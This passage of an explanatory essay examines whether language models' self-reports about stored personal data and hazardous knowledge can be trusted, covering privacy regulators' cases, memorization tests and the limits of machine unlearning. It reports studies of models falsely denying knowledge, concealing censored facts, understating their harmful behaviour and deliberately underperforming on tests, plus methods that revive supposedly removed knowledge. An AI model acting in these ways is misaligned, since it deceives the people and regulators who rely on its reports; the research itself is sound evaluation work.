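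The regulators accepted that the unstructured data made this technically hard, but concluded that OpenAI was not doing enough, given that it had collected vast amounts of personal information without sufficient measures to limit the collection. They also found that the files people could export from their ChatGPT accounts were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised clearer exports within six months.

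These findings on access concern accounts and training data, not the weights. To explain why it can't remove one person's data from a trained model, OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that its models do not contain or store copies of the information they learned from. It also acknowledged that the models sometimes disclose personal information in response to prompts. Both statements could be true if "copies" means separate files, but only the second matters for an access request. OpenAI had also trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information even when it was on the open web, so a refusal was weak evidence about what the weights held.

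The Austrian privacy organisation noyb sought a decision in April 2024 by filing a complaint with the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. The complaint was about both the error and the person's inability to get access to the data. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent the person a further reply that June, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority decided that the case was not its alone to handle, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The list of cases in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed it as pending in late October 2026.

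Neither the Irish settlement nor noyb's case has produced a ruling on whether Article 15 applies to the weights. Olejnik's (2023) complaint in Poland, *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, also alleges that OpenAI failed to honour the right of access.

### Ranking the true fact among false ones

Companies that want to test the model itself need a method that works for one person at a time. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes one, along with a test set called WikiMem. WikiMem contains more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people, taken from the public database Wikidata. For each person and fact, the method inserts the true value and false ones into the same sentence and measures how well the model predicts each version. It calibrates the scores, repeats the comparison with paraphrased sentences and records how high the true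 value ranks.

This test resembles the one Gekhman and colleagues used for hidden knowledge, but it starts from a person instead of a question and needs only the model's token probabilities. The model doesn't have to state anything about itself. Post-training that teaches it to refuse requests for addresses won't necessarily stop the test, because nobody asks the model for an address.

Staufer applied the method to 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion weights. The models associated more true facts with people who had a larger web presence, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. This is mildly reassuring for the woman, but the people tested had Wikidata entries, which makes them a poor sample of those who might make an access request. A private person who makes one may appear on only three web pages, one of which gives her address.

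The false values have to be as plausible as the true one, or a guess from the person's name alone could rank the true value first. For an address, the false values could be other house numbers on the same street. Even then, the result could be misleading if the model has learned the address of another woman with the same name.

The developer also has to know the true value, so the woman has to give the developer her address to find out whether its model contains it. The GDPR limits what the developer may do with the address, and CNIL specifies that such additional information may be used only to handle the request.

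### A hundred thousand requests

Suppose a company skips these tests and relies on the model's self-report. In an example with invented figures, 100,000 people ask whether the model contains their home address, and it has memorized the addresses of 1 percent of them. The model's answer is yes for 80 percent of the people whose addresses it has memorized and for 10 percent of the others.

| | Address memorized | Address not memorized | All |
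|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Model says no | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,700 people who receive a yes have their address in the weights, which is 7.5 percent. In general, if π is the share of people whose address the model has memorized, H its hit rate and F its false alarm rate, the chance that a yes is right is

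πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

False alarms outnumber hits because 99 times as many people can produce a false alarm as can produce a hit. The model in this example, with a d′ of about 2.1, is also much better at self-report than the commercial models Park and colleagues measured, which all scored below 1. For half of the yes answers to be correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.8 percent without losing any hits.

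A no is correct far more often than a yes, 99.8 percent of the time, but a model that said no to everybody would be right 99 percent of the time. And 200 people whose addresses are in the weights would receive a letter saying that they aren't there. The right of access exists for these people, and they would have no reason to pursue the matter.

Removing personal information from the training data makes a model's yes even less likely to be correct. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it now uses a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal information before training. If such a filter reduced the share of addresses the model memorized from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the model's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, a yes would be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

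If the model makes the same mistake about the same person each time, asking it again doesn't help much, but an independent test would. Suppose the company compares each person's true house number with 99 equally plausible ones and counts the address as memorized if the true number ranks first. When the model hasn't stored the address, the true number will still rank first by luck for one person in a hundred, which gives 990 false alarms among 99,000 such people. If the test also catches 80 percent of the memorized addresses, a positive result is right about 45 percent of the time, six times as often as a yes from the model.

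The company could then repeat the test with a second fact, such as the last two digits of a phone number, and require both facts to rank first. If luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other, only about ten false alarms remain. But the stricter test also misses more people. If the model has also stored the phone numbers of the same 1,000 people and each test separately catches 80 percent of them, the company finds 640 and misses 360. So a strict test is suitable for confirming that the weights hold someone's data, while a company that wants to tell people they are not in the weights needs a lenient one. Neither use requires asking the model. The company could ask it to help choose whom to test, but computing the rankings takes little more effort than asking, and anyone the model wrongly said was absent would never be tested.

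### When the answer is made up

Some of the 9,900 people who wrongly receive a yes will ask for details, and the model may generate an invented street and house number. The address was never in the weights, but the answer may still be personal data.

In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a much worse case. ChatGPT had stated that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and went to prison for it. The story was false, but it included his full name and details that resembled his real life. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune its model to stop it from producing inaccurate results. The Irish regulator now handles this complaint too.

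Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that whether a chatbot's invented statement about a person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. This seems sensible. A bedtime story that casts a neighbour as a dragon tells nobody anything about the neighbour, but someone who reads about an invented criminal conviction may believe it. An invented address given in answer to a serious question also appears factual, and could lead a stranger to the door of whoever lives there.

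A model's output can be personal data even if its weights are not. The EDPB makes this distinction in its draft guidelines when it separates an inference about Connor from the general statement behind it. A model trained without any data about the woman could invent the same address for her, so by the comparison of D with D′, the address would not make the weights data about her.

The board's earlier opinion is harder to reconcile with this. It recognises that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model infers it statistically. It also tells authorities to check that no output relates to the people whose data the developer used for training. On a literal reading, a false statement about someone in the training data would count against the model's anonymity, even if the model would have invented the same statement without that data. The final version of the guidelines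 could clarify this.

An access request is of limited use against falsehoods a chatbot makes up. If the chatbot has already told another user something false about the woman, that user's conversation history may contain it, but the company can't simply hand the history over because it also contains the other user's data. If nobody has asked about her yet, there is no record to disclose. A company that follows CNIL's advice and prompts its model about her may produce the first false statement about her while handling her request. To answer her, it would then have to work out whether it had found stored data or created new data.

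## Dangerous knowledge: ignorance, refusal and false denial

Unlike the woman and the songwriter, the safety official has no single text to compare with the model's output. Working knowledge of a hazardous subject may consist of thousands of facts. If she asks the model about the subject, it will probably reply with something like "I can't help with that".

### Three explanations for one reply

A pharmacist who says "I can't give you that" may have run out of the drug. He may instead have it but need a prescription, or have it and claim to have run out to end the conversation sooner.

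A model's reply can have the same three explanations. The model is ignorant if its weights don't hold the knowledge. If they do, the model is refusing when it declines to share the knowledge, and making a false denial when it says its weights don't hold it.

A model that has dangerous knowledge can truthfully say "I won't explain that", but not "I don't know". "I can't help with that" is ambiguous, because "can't" may mean that the model is unable to help or that its developer doesn't allow it. A model without this knowledge can also say "I won't explain that". This may be true, since the model would decline in any case, but it wrongly suggests that the model has something to withhold.

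A model that falsely denies knowing something may have misjudged what it knows rather than lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often misjudged its knowledge in Park and colleagues' trivia test, where it had no obvious reason to hide what it knew.

A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared refusals and knowledge in four models from 2024. It measured knowledge with chemistry questions related to dangerous work but mild enough that models almost never refuse them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent, yet GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but they scored 55 and 45 percent on the chemistry questions.

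### How training can shape the wording

Suppose a developer trains a model by grading its replies to hazardous questions, and the grader checks only for dangerous detail. "I won't explain that" and "I know nothing about that" then get the same grade, even if the second is false. The model may therefore learn whichever wording was more common in its example answers. To reward the true reply over the false one, the grader would need evidence of what the weights contain, such as the model's score on a test of the subject.

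Some training teaches models to claim ignorance. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and researchers sometimes train the model to reply with stock phrases. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists some that were already in use, including "I haven't learned about that topic" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." The second phrase would be false even if the unlearning had worked perfectly, because removing knowledge from the weights doesn't change what the developer trained the model on. *Distinguishable Deletion* adds polite refusals that refer to the user's question.

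When models turn down harmful requests, they rarely claim to be ignorant. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 sort the replies, after checking its labels against their own on a sample. The models replied without complying in 77 percent of cases. They gave an ethical or legal reason in 70 percent of these refusals, cited their developer's rules in 6 percent, and gave no reason in 23 percent. Only 1 percent, or around 25 replies, claimed an inability, such as a lack of knowledge or tools. The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent.

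These figures are mildly reassuring about false denials, but they record only each model's stated reason. A model might refuse on ethical grounds to explain a procedure it could not have explained anyway. The prompts also asked for harmful content, and a model might answer differently if the official asked whether it knew the subject.

### Deciding to refuse and giving a reason

Experiments on activations suggest that models refuse in much the same way whether they lack the knowledge to answer or the request is unsafe. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unverifiable, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were similar questions that the models could easily answer. For example, the first might ask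 how to find an invented person's phone number, and the second how to find a real private person's.

For each kind of refusal r, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations h at the end of the refused prompts and of their harmless counterparts:

d_r = E[h(refused prompt) − h(answered prompt)].

They then measured how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse in both situations. The similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where the two differences aligned most.

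The two kinds of refusal differed most in the last few layers, where the activations for missing knowledge favoured words such as "presently", and those for safety favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. In one example, adding the component specific to missing knowledge to the activations made the reply express more uncertainty. Adding the component specific to safety made the reply sound more concerned with safety.

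However, the two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable in earlier layers. A probe trained to recognise refusals for missing knowledge was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80 to 86 percent of the time on refusals for missing knowledge. The prompts about missing knowledge also concerned things nobody could know, such as facts about invented people, rather than real subjects the model had never learned. But if the grounds for refusal do take shape in late layers, post-training could change "I won't" to "I don't know" without changing whether the model refuses or what it knows. The official therefore shouldn't conclude that a new version has lost knowledge just because it words its refusals differently.

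### Models that conceal what they know

Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, which gives researchers real examples of models that withhold information they have learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused or stated falsehoods, but they sometimes answered correctly, so the information was in their weights.

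The researchers compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model's answers and checked with another model. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26 percent of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated matters, it revealed 73 percent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have had them.

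This is good evidence that training can make a model more likely to reveal information it has. The training may not have made the model generally honest, since fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the replies more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. The researchers chose questions that the models answered badly but not always wrongly, so 26 percent isn't a typical figure for censored models. None of the methods they tried eliminated false replies.

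The censored models were better at identifying false replies when the replies were presented as another model's than when they were their own. When the researchers attributed a reply to another model, the censored models judged whether it was truthful almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked the smaller model whether its own last reply had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

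Most of the falsehoods were about China, not about the models. A model that says the government has always protected Uyghur culture makes a false statement without claiming to be ignorant. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created a clearer case of false denial. They fine-tuned a model to answer personal questions as if every user were of a particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The denial was false because the model used that information in its replies. The replies often looked ordinary, so a reader might not notice the concealment. The experiment shows that a model can act on a fact while denying that it knows it, but not that any commercial model does so.

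### What 115 models deny about themselves

The largest study of how models deny things about themselves concerns consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each conversation, the model first chose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, then responded to it, and finally described what its thinking had been like and rated it on 16 scales. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of conversations at the first step and denied having experiences in 18.0 percent at the last.

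DeTure believes that developers train models to make these denials. The rates vary greatly between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made denials in 82 to 95 percent of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. The form of the question also matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made denials in 5 percent of conversations at the first step and 85 percent at the last. Training is a likely explanation for these differences, but DeTure did not test this by comparing the same model before and after the relevant training.

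The study also can't show whether the models' denials of having experiences are true, because nobody knows whether any of the 115 models is conscious. It measures whether a model's statements are consistent with what it does, for example whether a model that claims to have no preferences still chooses a prompt.

DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe its own states can't be trusted to describe anything else about itself, which would include its knowledge of hazardous subjects. This goes further than the evidence, because the study doesn't test whether models that deny being conscious are also more likely to deny knowing things. DeTure proposes fine-tuning experiments that could find out. The study does give the official a reason to be careful, since it suggests that a model's description of itself can depend on who developed the model and how somebody asks. But she has an advantage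 over DeTure, because she can check a model's denial by testing what it knows.

### Models that never learned the subject

It would help to know how a model behaves when "I don't know" is true. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models for which it is nearly true. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all of their data and the others after removing text about potentially dangerous biology.

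To find this text, they had another model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. In milder versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. On documents with known labels, the list flagged 98 percent of those it was meant to catch, but around half of everything it flagged was harmless.

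The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the original set, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another test, they presented each question without listing the options together, calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as an answer, and counted the most probable as its choice.

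| | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown together | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General knowledge and language, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

Guessing gives 25 percent on the biology tests. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is

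s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 1)/3.

With the options shown together, the unfiltered model could by this estimate answer 24 percent of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model 14 percent. With the options scored separately, the figures are 15 percent and approximately zero.

Even in this experiment, one test suggests that the filtered model was ignorant, and the other suggests that it knew something. Part of the 14 percent is probably skill at guessing, since the model also answered 49 percent of the removed questions correctly, and other models could answer those without seeing the question. But the filter missed a few relevant documents, and the model may have learned some facts from those or from related texts. "Known absence" here means only that the researchers know what they took out, and they have not proved that the model knows nothing.

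The filtered models could still use the information when the prompt included it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they were given the abstract containing the answer. "I don't know" can therefore be true of a model's weights even if a chatbot built on that model could find the answer with a web search and explain it. The official needs to decide whether she is asking about the weights or the whole product.

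The researchers didn't train these models to hold conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how they would answer questions about their own knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training and asking each whether it has knowledge of the subject. If both denied it equally often, the denial would be a trained phrase, true for the filtered model and mostly false for the unfiltered one. If the filtered model denied it more often, the self-reports would carry some information, and d′ would measure how much.

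### Testing instead of asking

Evidence suggests that asking a model what it can do is a poor way to find out. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of giving in when a user disagrees, breaking rules and lying under pressure. When the models were given only a description of each situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not noticeably better than smaller ones.

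One of the nine evaluations measured how well the models did in different subjects. Their predictions of their own results had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results, while the average results of other models had a correlation of 0.83. Models tend to do badly in the same subjects, so the official could make a reasonable guess about a new model from the test scores of existing ones, without asking it anything. That guess would fail if the developer had filtered the new model's training data, because other models wouldn't share the resulting weakness.

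Models also described themselves too favourably. On PropensityBench, which measures harmful behaviour, they denied nearly all of it, and their predicted rates were 42 percentage points too low on average. Most of this understatement disappeared when Blandfort and Pawar asked them about capable AI agents in general. These results concern models' behaviour, not their knowledge of hazardous facts, but a model that understates its harmful behaviour may well understate its hazardous knowledge too.

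*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures three things separately: a model's knowledge, using a bank of questions; its resistance to repeated attempts to obtain harmful help; and the harmfulness of the answers it does give. A model may know a lot and still refuse, so the knowledge score alone overstates the risk. A low compliance rate can understate the risk, because a model that refuses 95 percent of a thousand requests still answers 50, and some of those answers could be usable. *FUSE* doesn't add the scores together, because they measure different things in different units.

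A separate knowledge score also helps the official interpret what a model says. If a model scores well on a subject, "I won't discuss that" is a refusal and "I know nothing about that" is a false denial. If it scores badly, it may be ignorant, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions or asked them badly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that a test can expose a model that claims more ability than it has, but not one that claims less and deliberately underperforms to match.

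Developers have therefore taken precautions without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons capable of mass harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies required evidence that the capability was absent, and a model's own statement that it knows nothing can't provide that evidence.

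## Checking that something has been removed

A developer that finds the woman's address in its model may promise to remove it. The weights never held the address in a separate place, so nobody can confirm its removal by looking for a gap. Before she can check, she needs to know what would count as successful removal.

### The model that never saw the page

The usual aim of unlearning is a model like one that the developer had trained without the data. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data still end up with different weights, and it makes no sense to demand that the unlearned model match one particular retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives a definition that compares probabilities instead. As in the EDPB's test, A(D) is a model trained on all the data and A(D′) is one trained without the data in question, here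 her page. If U is the unlearning procedure, unlearning is exact if

U(A(D)) and A(D′) have the same probability distribution.

Any given set of weights is then as likely to come from unlearning the page as from never training on it.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two distributions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare it to differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much one person's data can affect a result. In that form, for every set T of possible models,

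P(U(A(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ is a small allowance on top. The limit also applies to whatever people later do with the model, such as asking it for an address.

Suppose a model trained without her page would guess her house number once in 500 tries, and δ is one in 100,000. If ε is 0.1, the unlearned model can produce the number at most 0.22 percent of the time. If ε is 1, the limit is 0.54 percent. If ε is 5, it is about 30 percent, which is hardly any protection. A claim of approximate unlearning therefore guarantees very little unless the developer states ε and δ.

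*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a procedure together with a certificate of what it achieves, and says that test results alone are not enough where privacy is at stake. Much of the work on language models provides no such certificate. Feng and colleagues call this work heuristic unlearning, and it aims to make a model refuse to produce the unwanted material.

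### Four remedies

Retraining is the only remedy that gives exact unlearning in general. The developer discards the model, deletes the data in question and trains a new model on the rest. CNIL calls this the most effective method and suggests doing it periodically, so that one retraining covers many requests. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that needs less computation, in which the developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one page means retraining one network on a twentieth of the data. But each network learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would probably make it a poor language model.

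A developer can instead change the existing weights. The obvious idea is to subtract whatever the page added, but a look at how training works shows why this isn't exact. At each step t, the training program updates the weights w using a small batch of texts x:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · g(w_t, x_t).

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the prediction error on those texts changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. If her page was in the batch at step 1,000, the developer could look up that step's change and subtract it from the final weights. But the program calculated every later gradient from weights that the page had already altered, so subtracting one step doesn't undo the page's effect on later steps.

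Training the model to decline also changes the weights, but it is meant to change the reply rather than remove the fact. The model learns to answer "I can't share that" when someone asks for the address.

An output filter leaves the weights alone. It checks the text on its way to the user and holds back anything on a list.

### OpenAI's blocklist

OpenAI uses a filter when people ask it to delete their data from ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI first verifies that the information belongs to the person who asked, then adds it (such as the person's name) to a blocklist. ChatGPT doesn't respond to prompts about a blocked name or display the name in its answers. OpenAI also leaves the information out of future training runs.

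The address can stay in the weights throughout. A filter on the woman's name alone might miss an answer to someone who described her without naming her. It could also suggest to strangers that she has complained, because the chatbot goes silent at her name in particular. CNIL warns that a blacklist can help identify the people who objected, and it prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in any output.

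OpenAI blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. The Canadian regulators say such verification will often be impossible. A John Smith who learns from his access request only that his name appears in the training data may therefore get no block either. OpenAI may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page, although it can now block single details about them.

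Canadian law gives people no explicit right to deletion, but they can withdraw their consent. The regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models or demonstrate why it couldn't. OpenAI replied that untraining isn't currently feasible. Each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any piece of data spreads through the model. No index records which data changed which weights.

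That explains well why nobody can remove one page exactly without retraining, but it doesn't rule out approximate methods, which are meant to work without such an index. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports in its overview that OpenAI retired both models under investigation, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and didn't build its current models on them. The federal office accepted that people now have an adequate way to request deletion from outputs and training data, but its finding doesn't mention deletion from the weights.

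### Asking again

Suppose a developer trains its model to answer every question about the woman with "I have no information about her". If she then asks the model whether it still contains her address, its answer shows only that the training worked, because she is testing the behaviour that the training changed.

She learns very little from a no. Suppose she starts out thinking the address is equally likely to be gone or merely hidden. If a model without the address answers no 99 percent of the time, and a model trained to hide it answers no 98 percent of the time, a no raises the probability of real removal from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. A yes doesn't prove that removal failed either, because a model retrained from scratch without her page might still answer yes, for the same reasons that models wrongly claim to hold other people's addresses.

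Asking for the address itself is better, particularly if the tester varies the question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which unlearned models produced supposedly forgotten facts when researchers rephrased the questions or translated them into other languages. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that changing the question format was enough to recover information after one well-known attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter.

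Feng and colleagues recommend another measure for exact texts, the adversarial compression ratio. It divides the length of a text y by the length of the shortest prompt x* that makes the model produce it under greedy decoding:

ratio = |y| / |x*|.

If a ten-token prompt makes the model produce a 200-token text, the ratio is 20, and most of the text must have come from the weights. Researchers applied this measure to the Harry Potter model and found the same ratio before and after unlearning.

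When a long prompt seems to revive removed knowledge, some of the answers may come from the prompt itself. In one experiment, researchers used a computer search to find a 100-token string that would revive an unlearned model's knowledge of hazard-related biology. With the string in front of each question, the model answered nearly 55 percent of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Feng and colleagues point out that it takes roughly 1,430 bits to specify that many answers, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500. This doesn't show that the string contained the answers. But when Feng and colleagues created a string using a copy of the model that had memorized the test, it raised the score of the ordinary model, which had not been made to forget anything, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

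### A thousand prompts without a leak

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to the unlearned model and the address never appears. If each question has a chance p of producing it, n independent questions all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, as with repeated attempts at extraction. The highest leak rate that would still give such a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

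If 1,000 questions produce no leak, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is no higher than 0.3 percent. At that rate, a popular product that received a million such questions would still reveal the address about 3,000 times. To show that the address appears less than once in a million tries, the developer would need about three million questions without a leak.

The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. If all 1,000 were direct questions in English, it doesn't cover questions in Polish or prompts that paste in the first line of the page that gave the address. A developer could divide the test among ten kinds of prompt, but with 100 of each, the bound for any one kind is 3 percent. Asking one question 1,000 times bounds the leak rate for that question alone. Nobody can draw a random sample of the prompts a determined person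 will try, because such a person looks for the ones the tester left out.

A clean test, however long, is therefore of limited use to the safety official. It is more useful to the woman, because the bound describes her main risk fairly well if the questions resemble what a curious neighbour would type.

### Hidden from the probe

Someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe to check whether they still encode the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. If the probe detects those facts, that is good evidence that the model still contains them. When a probe finds nothing, the facts may be gone, or unlearning may have disturbed the activations that the probe reads.

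A widely used method called RMU does the latter by design. It trains a model so that hazardous questions produce scrambled activations in some layers while the model handles other questions normally. Deeb and Roger report that probes on such models have low accuracy even though people can still get the models to answer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the same problem with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. The tool did not reveal the forgotten knowledge, but directly changing the weights often restored the models' scores nearly to their levels before unlearning.

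Comparing the model with one retrained without the removed material would show much more. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison the gold standard but says that retraining a modern language model for it is infeasible, so researchers use substitutes. One substitute is to teach a finished model about invented people, remove what it learned about some of them, and compare the result with a copy that never learned about those people. Making that copy requires repeating only the short extra training. For knowledge from pretraining, the closest substitute is a model trained on filtered data, like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained.

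### Bringing the rest back

If unlearning has only hidden a set of facts, a little further training on some of them may bring back the others. Deeb and Roger built a test on this idea. They first needed a strict definition of removal, and took the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the answer Y is really gone, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance, than if history had gone the other way. In the notation of information theory,

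I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the amount of information that the unlearned weights U(θ) carry about the answer. This works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

They then made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of 785 unrelated facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. They retrained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Since the facts were unrelated, learning that one event took place in 1912 couldn't teach the model the date of another. They measured the result as

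recovery rate = (score of the unlearned model) / (score of the original model),

with both scores taken on the 157 test facts after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every removal method tested that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because the questions had four options and a model could get some right by guessing. If the original model scored 60 percent, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about 79 percent of the knowledge had come back.

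The result was different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods stayed under 35 percent. Deeb and Roger also applied the retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 percent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, these two methods came close to real removal. Unfortunately, this result applies more to recently taught facts than to facts learned in pretraining, and many tests of unlearning use recently taught facts because they are convenient.

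The test can still miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because uncovering one fact then wouldn't uncover the others. To see how serious this is, they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so they knew the birthdays were still there. The model's score on the birthdays fell to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent.

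Later experiments found that the extra training needn't contain any of the forgotten facts to restore them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used additional text that gives no direct answer to the test questions. Yoon and colleagues describe one case from that paper, in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose score on hazard-related biology fell from 64.4 to 29.9 percent with RMU, then returned to 62.4 percent after a very small amount of training on permitted material. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 53, 7 and 50 percent. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern across many studies.

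The subject of the extra text seems to matter less than one would expect. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten of 200 invented authors. They then trained it either on other facts about those ten or on questions about different authors that had the same form as the test, "What is the full name of the author born in …?" The same-form questions restored the forgotten names more strongly with all three unlearning methods, and in one case the facts about the ten authors restored nothing. Yoon and colleagues attributed this to sentence structure. The direction of the facts may also have contributed. The material about the ten authors gave the name and asked for the birthplace, while the test did the reverse, and Berglund and colleagues had found that models trained in one direction often can't answer in the other.

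A low recovery figure can be a sign of failed unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave further training to 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through unlearning. A version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained little because the unlearning had severely damaged the model's general ability, and others because the unlearning had done almost nothing, which left nothing to regain. A recovery figure therefore needs to come with the score before the extra training and a measure of the model's general ability.

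High recovery can mislead too. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on questions about some invented people and found that it improved on questions about others, whom it had never encountered. Something in the way the questions were written gave the answers away. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) saw this in another kind of system, one that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Even a version retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after further training. What matters is the difference

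(score of the unlearned model after further training) − (score of a model that never had the facts, after the same training).

One drawback of a recovery test for the woman is that it needs many facts of the same kind. A developer that removed 785 people's addresses could retrain the model on 628 of them and test it on the other 157 to learn how well its removal method works on average. It couldn't do this for a single address. To run the test, it would also have to keep a list of the addresses it had promised to delete.

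### How good approximate unlearning can be

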